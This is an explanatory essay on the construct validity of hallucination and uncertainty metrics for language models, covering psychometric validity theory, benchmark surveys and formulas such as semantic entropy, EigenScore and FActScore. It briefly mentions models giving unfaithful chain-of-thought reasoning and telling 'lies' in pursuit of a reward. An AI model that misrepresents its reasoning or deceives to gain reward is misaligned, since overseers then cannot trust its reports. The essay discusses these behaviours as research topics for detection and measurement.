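# Construct validity of metrics for hallucination and unreliability in language models

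## What construct validity means for a hallucination metric

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, sometimes hallucinate, which means they write fluent text that is false or has no support in the document a user asked them to work from. People cannot check every answer by hand, so researchers have proposed many scores meant to flag the bad ones automatically. Some reflect how unsure a model is, some how well an answer fits its source, and some how far a model's behaviour has moved from where it started. Such a score has construct validity if it measures the thing it is named for. Psychologists introduced the term in the 1950s for tests of traits such as anxiety, which nobody can observe directly, and researchers who evaluate language models have since adopted it.

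A hypothetical but typical case shows the problem. A research group asks a model 1,000 trivia questions and marks each answer right or wrong. The group then asks every question ten more times and scores each original answer by how much the ten new answers disagree. Wrong answers mostly get higher scores than right ones, and the group publishes the score as a measure of hallucination.

The score separates right from wrong answers for one model on 1,000 questions, but calling it a hallucination metric also makes a claim about what produces the score, and several other explanations fit the same data. The wrong answers may be longer, which gives them more places to differ. The questions the model got wrong may be about obscure people, so the score could reflect obscurity, which a reader can judge from the question alone. Some wrong answers may come from misreading the question and contain no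 invented facts. A model that has absorbed a popular misconception may also repeat it ten times without variation, so that a falsehood gets the lowest possible score. The first dataset is not enough to tell which explanation is right, but each predicts different results on the next one.

Something similar happened in research on reasoning faithfulness, the degree to which a model's written reasoning reflects what produced its answer. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) examined probes, which are small classifiers trained on a model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing text). Unfaithful reasoning produced by instruction was the easiest kind to detect, with significant results in all seven models. But it was a poor stand-in for the real phenomenon, because probes trained on it did not transfer to either of the two sets of annotated cases. The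 only probes that did transfer were trained on reasoning in which a hint had influenced the model, and they transferred only for some models and sources. The paper therefore asks researchers to report how well surface features, and the question alone, predict the labels.

### Terms and statistics

A construct is a property that a metric is meant to measure but that nobody can observe directly, such as a model's uncertainty. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) treats a model's capabilities as constructs and contrasts them with a person's height, which can be measured directly with a tape measure. A metric is a rule that turns model outputs or internal states into a number, which its makers offer as a sign of a construct. Researchers test a metric by comparing its scores with labels, which are verdicts such as "hallucinated" or "correct". These labels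 come from people, a formula or a judge model, which is a language model instructed to grade another model's output. A confound is a property related to both the score and the label, so it can produce an association between them. Answer length and obscurity are possible confounds in the trivia study.

A metric is reliable if it gives nearly the same score when someone repeats the measurement under conditions that shouldn't make a difference. Language models make this hard. Lin (2027), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, reviews psychological research on language models and cites cases in which extra spaces, altered punctuation or reordered examples changed accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. A score that changes with punctuation is partly measuring punctuation. Lin also cites a case in which models agreed both that they were extroverts and that they were introverts.

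Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading a metric's score as a measure of the named construct, and a metric can be reliable without it. The System Hallucination Scale is a questionnaire on which people rate how reliable a model seems to them. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) reports an internal consistency of 0.87, where 1 would be perfect, but says that nobody has yet correlated the questionnaire with an objective measure of hallucination. The consistent ratings could instead reflect the tone of the answers or respondents' own trust in computers. One of the paper's proposed tests would check whether ratings on the source reliability questions track the share of citations that support their claims, and do so more closely than ratings on the other questions, as they should if those questions measure source reliability.

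Three statistics recur in the evidence on hallucination metrics. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen error gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-error; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A rank correlation measures how similarly two metrics order the same answers. It is 1 if the orders match, 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Cohen's kappa measures how much two raters agree beyond chance. It is observed agreement minus chance agreement, divided by one minus chance agreement, so it can be much lower than raw agreement. For example, two annotators who each pass 90% of answers would agree on 82% by chance, so if they agree on 90%, kappa is only 0.44.

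### Names, criteria and constructs

Psychologists worried about the names of tests before they had a theory of validity. In 1904 Edward Thorndike described the jingle fallacy, which is to assume that two measures capture the same thing because they share a name. In 1927 Truman Kelley added the jangle fallacy, which is to assume that two measures capture different things because they have different names. According to *Detecting jingle and jangle fallacies by identifying consistencies and variabilities*, Kelley's example was "intelligence" and "achievement". *Escaping the Jingle-Jangle Jungle* gives more recent examples of both fallacies. Two personality measures are called "orderliness", but a statement such as "I do unexpected things" may capture spontaneity, while "I can never find anything" is about order in the usual sense. Grit and conscientiousness, on the other hand, may be two names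 for one trait.

Jangle has had more attention than jingle, the use of one word for several ideas. *Beyond redundancy* attributes this to the available tools, since standard statistics can expose duplicate measures. Blötner (2025), in *Extending Lawson and Robins’ (2021) guideline for the evaluation*, recommends a check for both problems. Researchers state in advance which outside variables should correlate equally with the two measures and which should not, and then compare the correlations. Both mistakes are easy to make in hallucination research. "Faithfulness" can refer to reasoning faithfulness or to source faithfulness, which is whether the document or context the model received supports its output, and success in detecting one is not evidence of success in detecting the other. A "confidence" score and a "hallucination" score may come from the same probabilities inside the model.

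Cronbach and Meehl (1955) set out the theory of construct validity in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*. Both had served on an American Psychological Association committee that worked from 1950 to 1954 on what researchers should investigate about a test before publishing it. Testers commonly chose a criterion, an outcome they cared about, and correlated the test with it. This is enough for an employer, who doesn't need to know what a test with wooden blocks measures if it predicts good work. Construct validity matters when no available criterion fully defines the quality being measured.

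Cronbach and Meehl's main example closely resembles the trivia study. Suppose that test X correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam. This correlation is enough to support a claim about prediction, but not a claim that test X measures proneness to anxiety, because the test might equally measure academic ambition. If it measured ambition, a threat to the students' money should give a different result from a threat to their grades. Cronbach and Meehl then add further imagined findings. Test X correlates 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness, 0.68 with an established anxiety scale, and hardly at all with social class or vocational aim. The near-zero correlations matter as much as the high ones because they make ambition an unlikely explanation. A single AUROC on a single dataset is comparable to the palm-sweating correlation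 without the later evidence.

Cronbach and Meehl also doubted that a criterion deserves more trust than the test it is used to check. In one example, a psychologist compares a test of "compulsive rigidity" with a psychiatrist's ratings. The psychiatrist has rated an easy-going patient as rigid, partly because the patient leaned over to straighten a desk blotter. That behavior is no better a sample of rigidity than the test is, so a disagreement between the test and the rating doesn't show that the test is wrong. Hallucination labels are often no better than the metric they are used to check, particularly when a judge model supplies them. A metric can even become more trustworthy than the criterion that first supported it. People first judged temperature by touch, but they now trust a thermometer over touch when the two disagree. Near-perfect agreement with a criterion can also be a bad sign.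 An intelligence-test item that correlated 0.95 with age among schoolchildren would be suspect, and a hallucination metric that reproduced one benchmark's labels almost exactly might reflect how the benchmark was built.

Cronbach and Meehl proposed validating a construct against a nomological network, a set of laws that connect it to other constructs and to things one can observe, rather than against a single criterion. One might expect a model's uncertainty, for example, to fall when a user puts the correct answer in the prompt, to rise as facts get rarer, and to stay the same when someone rewrites an answer at greater length. A metric counts as a measure of the construct if it behaves as the network predicts. The network has to be public, because people who mean different things by a word cannot rely on the same validation. If one psychologist takes aggressiveness to mean assault and another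 includes repressed hostility, the same evidence can count against a test of aggressiveness under the first definition and support it under the second. Two research groups with different definitions of hallucination face the same difficulty.

They also wanted researchers to estimate how valid a test is rather than simply declare it valid. If creativity is theoretically independent of knowledge, and a creativity test correlates 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge, then at least 16% (0.40 squared) of the reliable variance, or spread, in the creativity test's scores is unrelated to creativity. The same calculation applies to a hallucination score that correlates 0.40 with answer length, provided that length is irrelevant to hallucination as the score's makers define it.

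### The multitrait-multimethod matrix

Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, gave researchers a way to lay out evidence of construct validity in a table. They asked for both convergent validity, which is evidence that different metrics of the same construct agree, and discriminant validity, which is evidence that a metric does not agree too closely with measures of other constructs. Both are necessary because a test's scores depend on its method as well as on the trait it targets. To separate the two effects, a researcher measures at least two constructs, each with at least two methods, and correlates every score with every other.

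The following invented example uses two methods to measure two constructs, uncertainty and source faithfulness. In repeated sampling, the model answers the same question many times and a program measures how much the answers agree. In the other method, a judge model rates how unsure an answer seems, or compares the answer with the source and rates how well the source supports it. All four scores are scaled so that higher numbers indicate more uncertainty or less faithfulness.

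| Invented correlations | Uncertainty, by sampling | Source faithfulness, by sampling | Uncertainty, by judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source faithfulness, by sampling | 0.60 | | |
| Uncertainty, by judge | 0.35 | 0.10 | |
| Source faithfulness, by judge | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.60 |

The two uncertainty scores correlate at 0.35, and so do the two faithfulness scores. Scores for different constructs correlate at 0.60 when they come from the same method. The method behind a score is therefore a better guide to which other scores it correlates with than the construct it is named after. This may be because the judge marks down clumsy prose whichever construct it is scoring, or because long answers vary more from sample to sample in every respect.

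The correlation between the uncertainty and faithfulness scores drops from 0.60 to 0.10 when the uncertainty score comes from sampling and the faithfulness score from the judge. A true link between the constructs should hold when the method changes, so the 0.60 is not good evidence that a model strays from its source when it is unsure.

A simple model gives rough sizes for the two influences. Suppose that each score is the sum of a part from its construct, a part from its method and random noise, and that the two methods have nothing in common. Then the 0.35 correlation between methods is the share of the variance that comes from the construct. The constructs account for only 0.10 of the 0.60 correlation within a method, so the method accounts for the other 0.50, which is half of each score's variance. The remaining 0.15 is noise.

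Campbell and Fiske set four conditions for such a matrix. First, correlations between different measures of the same construct should be clearly above zero. Second, they should be higher than correlations between scores that share neither construct nor method. Third, they should be higher than correlations between different constructs measured by the same method. Fourth, the constructs should relate to one another in the same pattern whatever the method. The invented matrix meets the first two conditions, since 0.35 is above both zero and 0.10, but fails the third, since 0.35 is below 0.60. It can hardly test the fourth, because two constructs give almost no pattern to compare across methods.

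Real matrices often looked worse. In data on schoolchildren that Kelley and Krey published in 1934, classmates' ratings of courtesy, honesty, poise and school drive correlated with one another at 0.63 to 0.78. Ratings of each trait correlated with a word-association test of the same trait at only 0.10 to 0.16. Burwen and Campbell's 1957 study of attitudes to authority shows how relying on a single method can mislead. In interviews, attitudes toward one's father and one's boss correlated at 0.64, which suggests a general attitude to authority. When one attitude was measured by interview and the other by checklist, the correlation was 0.19 or 0.08, depending on which attitude the interview covered. Even measures of the same attitude, toward the boss, correlated at −0.10 across the two methods.

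Campbell and Fiske thought that failing the third condition was probably typical of research on individual differences. So a metric that fails it can still be useful, and the invented uncertainty scores do have something in common. But the failure means that nobody should take a correlation between two scores from one method at face value, and many comparisons of hallucination metrics rely on such correlations.

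### Correcting for unreliability

Noise distorts these comparisons too. If two metrics both contain random error, the errors dilute the correlation between them, and the metrics look more distinct than they are. The standard correction divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities:

corrected r = r / √(reliability of metric 1 × reliability of metric 2)

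Suppose an uncertainty score and a hallucination score correlate at 0.72, with reliabilities of 0.80 and 0.75. To correct for measurement error, we divide 0.72 by the square root of the product of the reliabilities (about 0.775), which gives about 0.93. Most of the apparent difference between the scores was noise, and the two metrics may measure the same thing. A paper that presented 0.72 as proof that the scores are related but different might therefore commit the jangle fallacy, which is treating one thing as two because it has two names.

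The accuracy of the corrected correlation depends on the reliability estimates. If the reliabilities are 0.90 and 0.85 instead of 0.80 and 0.75, the same observed correlation of 0.72 is corrected to 0.82, which makes it more plausible that the metrics measure two constructs. The correction also assumes that the two metrics' errors are independent. If both metrics use the same ten sampled answers, an unusual sample shifts both scores in the same direction, and the correction overstates how closely the constructs are related.

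Correcting a correlation for attenuation cannot distinguish a shared construct from a shared method. Campbell and Fiske's data include measurements of hunger and thirst in laboratory animals from Anderson's 1937 study. On an activity wheel, the two drives correlated at 0.87, with reliabilities of 0.83 and 0.92, which gives a corrected correlation of almost exactly 1. From that result alone, a researcher would conclude that hunger and thirst are the same thing. In an obstruction box, however, the correlation was 0.54, and Campbell and Fiske concluded that the wheel was dominating the scores. A researcher who finds a corrected correlation near 1 between two hallucination metrics should look for a second measurement method before merging them.

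### Validity as an argument

Samuel Messick combined the various kinds of validity into a single concept in 1989, and the American professional standards for testing adopted much the same view in their 2014 edition. As Lin describes this view, validity belongs to an interpretation of a score, not to the instrument. A scale that works for people does not stay valid when a language model fills it in. By the same reasoning, evidence that a metric tracks wrong answers to trivia questions does not show that it finds unsupported sentences in medical summaries.

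Evidence for construct validity comes from five sources. Content evidence concerns coverage, for instance whether the test cases include confident falsehoods as well as hesitant ones. Evidence about response processes concerns how the score is produced, for instance whether a probe reacts to falsehood or to an unusual topic. Internal structure is how the parts of a composite score relate to each other. Relations to other variables include everything in Campbell and Fiske's matrix. Messick also counted the consequences of using a score, which for a hallucination metric would include the correct answers that a filter withholds from users.

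Lin (2026), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, sets out the causal account of Borsboom and colleagues (2004), which requires more than accumulated evidence. On this account, a measure is valid only if the attribute exists in the thing being tested and changes in the attribute cause changes in the score. For language models, the first condition is an open question. A model can endorse the statement "I worry about the future" every time it is asked, but correlations among such answers do not show that it has anything like anxiety. Uncertainty is an easier case, because a model does assign probabilities to what it writes. It is less clear that "hallucination" refers to a single quantity inside the model. The second condition suggests experiments in which researchers change the attribute and check whether the score changes. Cronbach and Meehl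 likewise thought that a retest after a deliberate intervention was more powerful than one after uncontrolled experience. Lin advises researchers to rename or refine a construct that fails validation.

### A review of 445 benchmarks

Schimmack complains in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few psychologists follow Cronbach and Meehl's advice, so the construct validity of many popular measures is unknown. The broadest survey of construct validity for language models is *Measuring what Matters*, by Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025). It examined benchmarks, which are sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Hallucination metrics depend on benchmarks for their labels, so a flaw in a benchmark affects every metric that researchers test on it.

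Bean and colleagues started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, three in machine learning from 2018 to 2024 and three in language processing from 2020 to 2024. A keyword search cut these to 2,189. A language model, GPT-4o mini, then screened out off-topic papers, leaving 522, and 29 expert reviewers kept 445 of those. Each paper had one reviewer, who coded what the benchmark was supposed to measure, its tasks, its scoring and the claims its authors drew from it.

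Most of the papers (78.2%) defined the phenomenon they set out to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested. "Harmlessness" is a typical example of a contested phenomenon. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. In 12.3% of the benchmarks, all the items came from readily available data, and in another 27.0% some did. Exact matching, which counts an answer as right only if it is identical to a reference, was at least part of the scoring in 81.3%. Only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

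Just over half of the papers (53.4%) offered some evidence of construct validity. That figure is generous by the standards of 1955, since it includes papers that only suggested their design captured users' intentions better. Comparisons with other benchmarks of similar phenomena, which can provide evidence of convergent validity, appeared in 35.2%.

These numbers are approximate. Two reviewers coded a random sample of 46 papers, and their agreement was moderate, averaging 0.52 on a statistic related to Cohen's kappa. The conferences also leave out benchmarks that companies release without peer review. An error of a few points either way would not change the conclusions about statistical testing or real-world tasks, but the share of "contested" definitions depends more on the reviewer's judgement.

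The review ends in eight recommendations:

- define the phenomenon, and measure its components separately;
- control for unrelated skills, such as following a strict answer format;
- sample items that represent the whole task;
- state the limits of any reused data;
- test for contamination, the presence of test items in a model's training data;
- use statistics to compare models;
- analyse the errors;
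- justify the claim of validity.

Bean and colleagues applied them to GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems. They judged it generally valid as a test of grade-school mathematics, but less clearly valid as a test of "logical reasoning", the broader ability that people often infer from its scores. They also noted that models do markedly worse on new questions of the same type, probably because the original questions had leaked into training data.

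*The Proxy Presumption* (2026), a smaller survey, applied the psychologists' categories more strictly, and to measures that resemble hallucination metrics more than benchmarks do. It coded 17 papers that turn text embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, into measures of social qualities such as ideology. One paper fully established convergent validity, 12 partly established it and four did not. None fully established discriminant validity, 11 partly established it and six did not. Two papers that both report a measure of "bias" could therefore be measuring different mixtures of bias and irrelevant features of the text. *The Proxy Presumption* calls this a setting for the jangle fallacy, but using one name for two different things is the jingle fallacy, which Thorndike described in 1904.

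## What the main metrics compute

Papers that report a "hallucination score" can compute quite different things, so a test of construct validity has to start from the formulas. Uncertainty scores use the probabilities, repeated samples, internal states or self-assessment of the model that wrote the answer. Source faithfulness scores compare the finished text with a document, and factuality scores compare it with facts about the world. Each metric relies on an assumption that links its score to hallucination, and it is valid only to the extent that the assumption holds.

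Most uncertainty scores depend on how a language model generates text. The model produces one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. A program then picks one, usually with some randomness, so the same question can get different answers.

### Competing definitions of uncertainty

In *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026) compared 46 uncertainty scores and noted that the field has no universally accepted definition of what these scores estimate. They treat uncertainty as a property of the question, namely how the model spreads probability over possible answers. Other researchers treat it as a property of a single response, and some call that "confidence".

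The difference affects how researchers should test a score. Suppose a model answers "Paris" nine times in ten and "Lyon" once. Under the first definition, both answers have the same uncertainty because they answer the same question, while under the second, "Lyon" is far less certain. Researchers usually test both kinds of score by checking whether they predict the quality of one observed response, but even a flawless measure of uncertainty about the question would give "Paris" and "Lyon" the same number.

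*Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli et al., 2026) surveys 159 papers. It defines uncertainty as the dispersion of the model's predictive state, and confidence as the model's belief that its prediction is correct. Researchers can't look up the true dispersion, so they evaluate a score against something they can label. In 146 of the 159 papers, that was whether the answer was correct. A score might measure dispersion well but predict errors badly, or the reverse.

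Researchers also disagree about how to divide uncertainty by its cause. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, and more data can reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from variation in the right answers themselves. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of creative writing, where one prompt has many equally good responses. Only epistemic uncertainty is a reason to expect a hallucination. If a model is asked five times for "a river in France" and names a different river each time, all five answers may be right, but a score based on variation would still be high.

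The standard way to separate the two imagines many versions of the model, each with different parameters θ (the numbers a model learns in training):

H[y | x] = E[H[y | x, θ]] + I[y; θ | x]

The left side is the total uncertainty about the answer y to a question x. The first term on the right is the average uncertainty within each version, which is aleatoric. The second is the disagreement between versions, which is epistemic. Liang and colleagues explain that this decomposition can't be applied directly to large language models because their parameters are too numerous and often too inaccessible. The boundary between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty also depends on the information available. For example, two categories that overlap on one measured feature seem impossible to separate until someone measures a second feature.

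Ou and colleagues consider the division too crude for language models. They sort uncertainty by whether randomness enters through the input, the parameters, the token probabilities or the procedure that picks tokens. Liang and colleagues sort scores by whether researchers observe uncertainty in the updates made by individual components, the hidden state (the list of numbers that carries information from layer to layer), the token probabilities or the meanings of the answers. Two papers on "uncertainty" may therefore differ about what it belongs to, what causes it and where to look for it.

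### Token probabilities

The simplest scores use the probabilities of the tokens in an answer. Multiplying them gives the probability of the whole sequence, and researchers usually take the negative logarithm:

sequence score = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_T)

Here p₁ is the probability of the first token given the question, p₂ is the probability of the second given the question and the first token, and so on through all T tokens. The score is 0 if every token has probability 1, and it rises as the answer becomes less probable. It also rises with length. Five tokens with probability 0.8 each give 1.12, while twenty such tokens give 4.46, although every token has the same probability.

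Perplexity removes this effect by averaging:

perplexity = exp(sequence score / T)

Both answers now get 1.25. Length-normalised entropy extends the idea to several sampled answers. A program divides each answer's sequence score by its own length and averages the results:

length-normalised entropy = (1/S) × Σ (sequence score of answer s / length of answer s)

S is the number of samples, often ten. All these scores rest on the assumption that a model gives lower probabilities to text when it lacks the relevant knowledge.

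Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, interpret dividing by length as assuming that expected uncertainty does not depend on sentence length. They used it because it had worked in practice, but found "little theoretical justification in the literature". If longer answers contain more guesses, the division removes part of the signal. It can also hide a single invented detail. In a sentence of twenty tokens, nineteen might have probability 0.99 and one, a guessed year, probability 0.05. The sentence's perplexity would be 1.17, lower than the 1.25 of the answers above, in which no token was a wild guess.

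Two variants use more of the model's output. Mean token entropy uses the full probability distribution at each step, including tokens the model did not pick. Pointwise mutual information compares each token's probability with and without the question. If removing the question doesn't change the probabilities, the answer may be a stock phrase that has little to do with the question.

None of these scores separates uncertainty about facts from uncertainty about wording. When asked for the capital of France, a model that puts all its probability on answers naming Paris still divides it among "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital Paris".

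### Semantic entropy

Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to ignore differences in wording. A program first samples several answers to a question, ten in their main experiments. It then sorts them into groups with the same meaning. Two answers belong together if each entails the other, which means that if either is true, so is the other. The program judges this in the context of the question, so "Paris" can match "The capital of France is Paris". Finally, it calculates the entropy of the groups:

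semantic entropy = −Σ P(group) × log P(group)

In the main version, P(group) comes from the model's probabilities for the answers in the group. A simpler "discrete" version uses the share of samples in each group, so it works even when a company does not reveal its model's probabilities.

Suppose someone asks a model ten times when a bridge opened. Six answers mean 1932, three mean 1934 and one means 1936. The discrete score is:

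−(0.6 log 0.6 + 0.3 log 0.3 + 0.1 log 0.1) = 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90

The entropy is measured in nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. For ten sampled answers, it ranges from 0 if they all have the same meaning to 2.30 if each has a different meaning.

The calculation does not use the true date, so the score is 0.90 whether the bridge opened in 1932, 1936 or 1950. If all ten answers are 1932, the score is 0 whether or not that date is correct. A score that depends only on agreement among samples cannot detect a falsehood that the model repeats in every sample, however many samples are taken.

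Farquhar and colleagues therefore limited their claim to confabulations, which they define as claims that are "both wrong and arbitrary". An answer is arbitrary if it "is sensitive to irrelevant details such as random seed", the number that starts the random choice of tokens. In their example, a model asked for the target of the drug sotorasib sometimes gives the correct protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the incorrect G12D. They exclude consistent errors that a model learned from faulty training data, "lies" in pursuit of a reward, and systematic failures of reasoning or generalization. They consider it unhelpful to group such different mechanisms under the word "hallucination".

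Their labels were broader than this definition because they tested whether semantic entropy predicted wrong answers of any kind. They therefore describe their results as a lower bound on how well it detects confabulations, which is reasonable because consistent errors can only make the score look worse. But a test limited to confabulations would be partly circular. If a confabulation is by definition a wrong answer that varies between samples, a score that measures this variation will find most confabulations almost automatically. Experiments can establish how many of a model's errors vary between samples, and how often correct answers do too.

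The score also depends on the grouping step. When Farquhar and colleagues asked a model when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, some samples gave "1998" and others "1 October 1998". The program put these compatible answers in separate groups, which raised the score. Whether a year and a full date count as the same answer depends on the purpose of the question, which the formula does not take into account.

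To apply semantic entropy to longer texts, Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people and extracted 150 factual claims from them. For each claim, a language model wrote questions that the claim might answer, and GPT-4 answered each question three more times. They computed semantic entropy over those answers and the original claim, then averaged it across the questions to get the claim's score. An unclear question can therefore raise the score of a claim that the model would otherwise repeat reliably.

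### Other measures of agreement

Many other scores also start from repeated answers. They assume that incompatible answers to one question indicate that the model has no stable underlying belief about it. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* states this assumption explicitly. SelfCheckGPT (2023) checks whether a response is consistent with the model's other responses to the same prompt. One version uses an entailment model, another asks a language model whether a sampled response supports a given sentence, and others compare numerical representations of the texts or count overlapping words. Liang and colleagues point out that the word-counting version measures similarity of wording, not meaning. A reader therefore can't tell from the name "SelfCheckGPT" alone which kind of similarity a paper measured.

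The choice of formula affects the score even when the samples and groups are the same. The table below applies four rules to four possible outcomes of asking a question ten times. The second rule, NumSet, counts the groups. The third, LabelProb, is one minus the share of answers in the largest group. The fourth, DegMat, is the average dissimilarity over all pairs of answers, including each answer paired with itself. For simplicity, two answers have a similarity of 1 if they are in the same group and 0 otherwise.

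| Sizes of the meaning groups | Semantic entropy | NumSet | LabelProb | DegMat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 6, 3, 1 | 0.90 | 3 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| 7, 1, 1, 1 | 0.94 | 4 | 0.30 | 0.48 |
| Ten groups of 1 | 2.30 | 10 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Semantic entropy and NumSet rank the 7-1-1-1 outcome as more uncertain than 6-3-1 because it has more distinct answers. LabelProb and DegMat rank it as less uncertain because more of its answers agree. Neither order is wrong, since "uncertainty" does not specify which feature should count. All four give their lowest score when all ten answers match, so combining them would not reveal an error that the model repeats every time.

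The metrics' names can also mislead. "LabelProb" sounds like the probability of an answer, but Agnimo and colleagues, who checked the formulas in a widely used software package, warn against reading it as a version of sequence probability. Alansari and Luqman (2025), in *Large Language Models Hallucination*, list uncertainty-based and self-consistency-based detection as separate families, but semantic entropy fits both descriptions. Agreement between scores from the two families may therefore come from a shared method.

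Some methods paraphrase the question between samples. A model that has learned a misconception in one phrasing might give a different answer in another. But the score also rises if a paraphrase changes the question's meaning, so it reflects both the model's uncertainty and the quality of the paraphrases.

### Self-assessment

Another approach is to ask the model about its own answer. P(True), which dates from 2022, gives the model a question and a proposed answer, asks whether the answer is true or false, and records the probability of the token "True". Agnimo and colleagues turn this into an uncertainty score by taking the negative natural logarithm, so a probability of 0.9 gives 0.11 and a probability of 0.1 gives 2.30. This assumes that a model can recognise a wrong answer it has just produced. Unlike a measure of agreement, P(True) could in principle flag an answer that the model gives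 every time. It will fail if the misconception that produced the answer also leads the model to judge it true.

"P(True)" refers to several procedures. Agnimo and colleagues ran three of them. The first is the one just described, the second also shows the model ten sampled answers, and the third prompts the model for a verdict ten times and counts how often it is "True". Farquhar and colleagues showed the model the sampled answers together with up to 20 solved examples, each with the correct verdict, so their version depends on labelled data as well as on the model's assessment of its own answer. A result for one version may not apply to the others.

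Stated confidence is a score taken only from the model's text, such as a statement that it is "90% confident" or "almost certain". Using it assumes that the words reflect something about how the model arrived at its answer, but they may only reflect how people write about such topics. Liang and colleagues report that these statements are often overconfident, and that researchers have tried to correct this through training. Some train the model to imitate the confidence of a larger model, or to reproduce another uncertainty score. The model's stated confidence is then partly a copy of that other measure, so agreement between the two is weak evidence that either is valid.

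Calibration, the match between stated confidence and actual accuracy, is a common test for confidence scores, but scores can easily pass it without being useful. A model that is right 70% of the time and always reports 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, even though its scores cannot distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

### Hidden states

Researchers with access to a model's internals can use its hidden states. EigenScore, which a method called INSIDE introduced, applies the logic of repeated sampling to them. A program takes the hidden state at the last token of each of ten answers and builds a ten-by-ten matrix of how these vectors relate to one another. It adds a small constant, 0.001 in Agnimo and colleagues' version, to the diagonal and computes the matrix's eigenvalues, which show how far the vectors spread in independent directions. The score is the average of their logarithms:

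EigenScore = (1/S) × Σ log λ_k

EigenScore is high when the answers' hidden-state vectors point in many directions, because many eigenvalues are then large. Ten identical answers produce ten identical vectors, which leave one large eigenvalue and nine equal to 0.001, so the score is very low. EigenScore does not sort answers by meaning because it assumes that answers with different meanings have hidden states that are far apart. It still fails to detect errors that the model repeats consistently across answers.

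Probes use a model's hidden states and need no repeated sampling. SAPLMA (2023), for example, uses them to predict whether a statement is true. It assumes that hidden states differ between true and false statements, and that they differ in the same way on new topics.

A probe can in principle detect errors that no measure of agreement can. Liang and colleagues argue this formally. The hidden state determines the token probabilities, which determine how often each meaning occurs, and each step discards information. If a correct answer and an error have different hidden states that lead to the same distribution of meanings, a score computed from the meanings cannot distinguish them, but a probe could. In one illustration with a small model, the sampled answers to a mathematics question agreed on a wrong result, although the hidden state was close to a direction associated with uncertainty.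 The argument shows only that the hidden state may contain this additional information. In Liang and colleagues' tests, classifiers gained little from the hidden state once they had the sampled meanings, although it helped most with confident errors.

What a probe measures also depends on its training labels. Of the 41 hidden-state methods in the survey, 34 estimate something defined on the model's output, such as the correctness of an answer. Semantic entropy probes are trained to predict semantic entropy from the hidden state. A perfect one would give a consistent error, such as a popular misconception, the same low score that semantic entropy does. P(IK), short for "I know", is also a hidden-state probe, but it is trained on whether sampled answers to a question were correct. Its labels therefore reflect consistent errors, and it would score a popular misconception differently.

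Related methods measure how far a hidden state is from the hidden states of a set of training examples. They usually use the Mahalanobis distance, which adjusts for how much the examples vary in each direction. Agnimo and colleagues suggest that such scores indicate unfamiliar input rather than doubt about a response. If so, the scores come close to measuring obscurity, one of the confounds in the trivia study.

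### Entailment models

Source faithfulness scores estimate whether a source text supports an output. Most developed from entailment models, which take two texts and give the probabilities that the first entails the second, contradicts it, or does neither.

*Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao et al., 2025) describes how the methods changed. SummaC compares sentences of the document with sentences of the summary and combines the entailment scores. A summary sentence that draws on two distant passages can score badly because neither passage supports it alone. AlignScore compares larger chunks of text, using a model trained on several tasks that involve matching texts by meaning. Labelled examples are scarce, so MiniCheck is trained on errors that GPT-4 wrote for the purpose, which assumes that these errors resemble those that models make on their own.

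The Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model (HHEM) comes from the company Vectara, where several of Tamber's co-authors work. It takes a passage and a summary and estimates whether the passage supports the summary. Vectara reports the share of a model's summaries that fail this check as the model's hallucination rate. The open version 2.1 is small by current standards, with 110 million parameters. Vectara keeps most details of the training confidential, but the data included the training portion of RAGTruth, a collection of model outputs in which people marked unsupported passages. HHEM may have learned those annotators' habits, so high agreement with other RAGTruth labels would be weaker evidence of accuracy than high agreement with labels from an unrelated project.

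Source faithfulness scores measure whether the source supports a summary, not whether the summary is true. A summary that accurately repeats an error in its source is therefore faithful, and adding a true fact from elsewhere makes a summary unfaithful. In FaithBench, a set of summaries that people annotated for hallucinations, annotators used the label "benign" for information that was absent from the article but supported by world knowledge. A source faithfulness score should flag such additions and a factuality score should not, so a low correlation between the two could mean that both scores are working as intended.

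### Atomic claims

A single verdict on a long text hides how much of it is wrong. FActScore, a method from 2023, divides a text into atomic claims, short statements that each contain one fact, and checks each against a knowledge source such as Wikipedia. Its basic output is the share of claims that the source supports:

precision = supported claims / all claims

This assumes that dividing the text preserves its meaning and that the source is complete enough that "unsupported" usually means "false". The second assumption is doubtful for obscure people, because Wikipedia may leave out a great deal about them.

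A model can also get a perfect precision by writing a single safe sentence. Later metrics therefore reward quantity as well. The LongWiki test, which Agnimo and colleagues used, computes recall@K, the number of supported claims divided by a quota K, with a maximum of 1. It combines the two in F1@K:

F1@K = 2 × precision × recall@K / (precision + recall@K)

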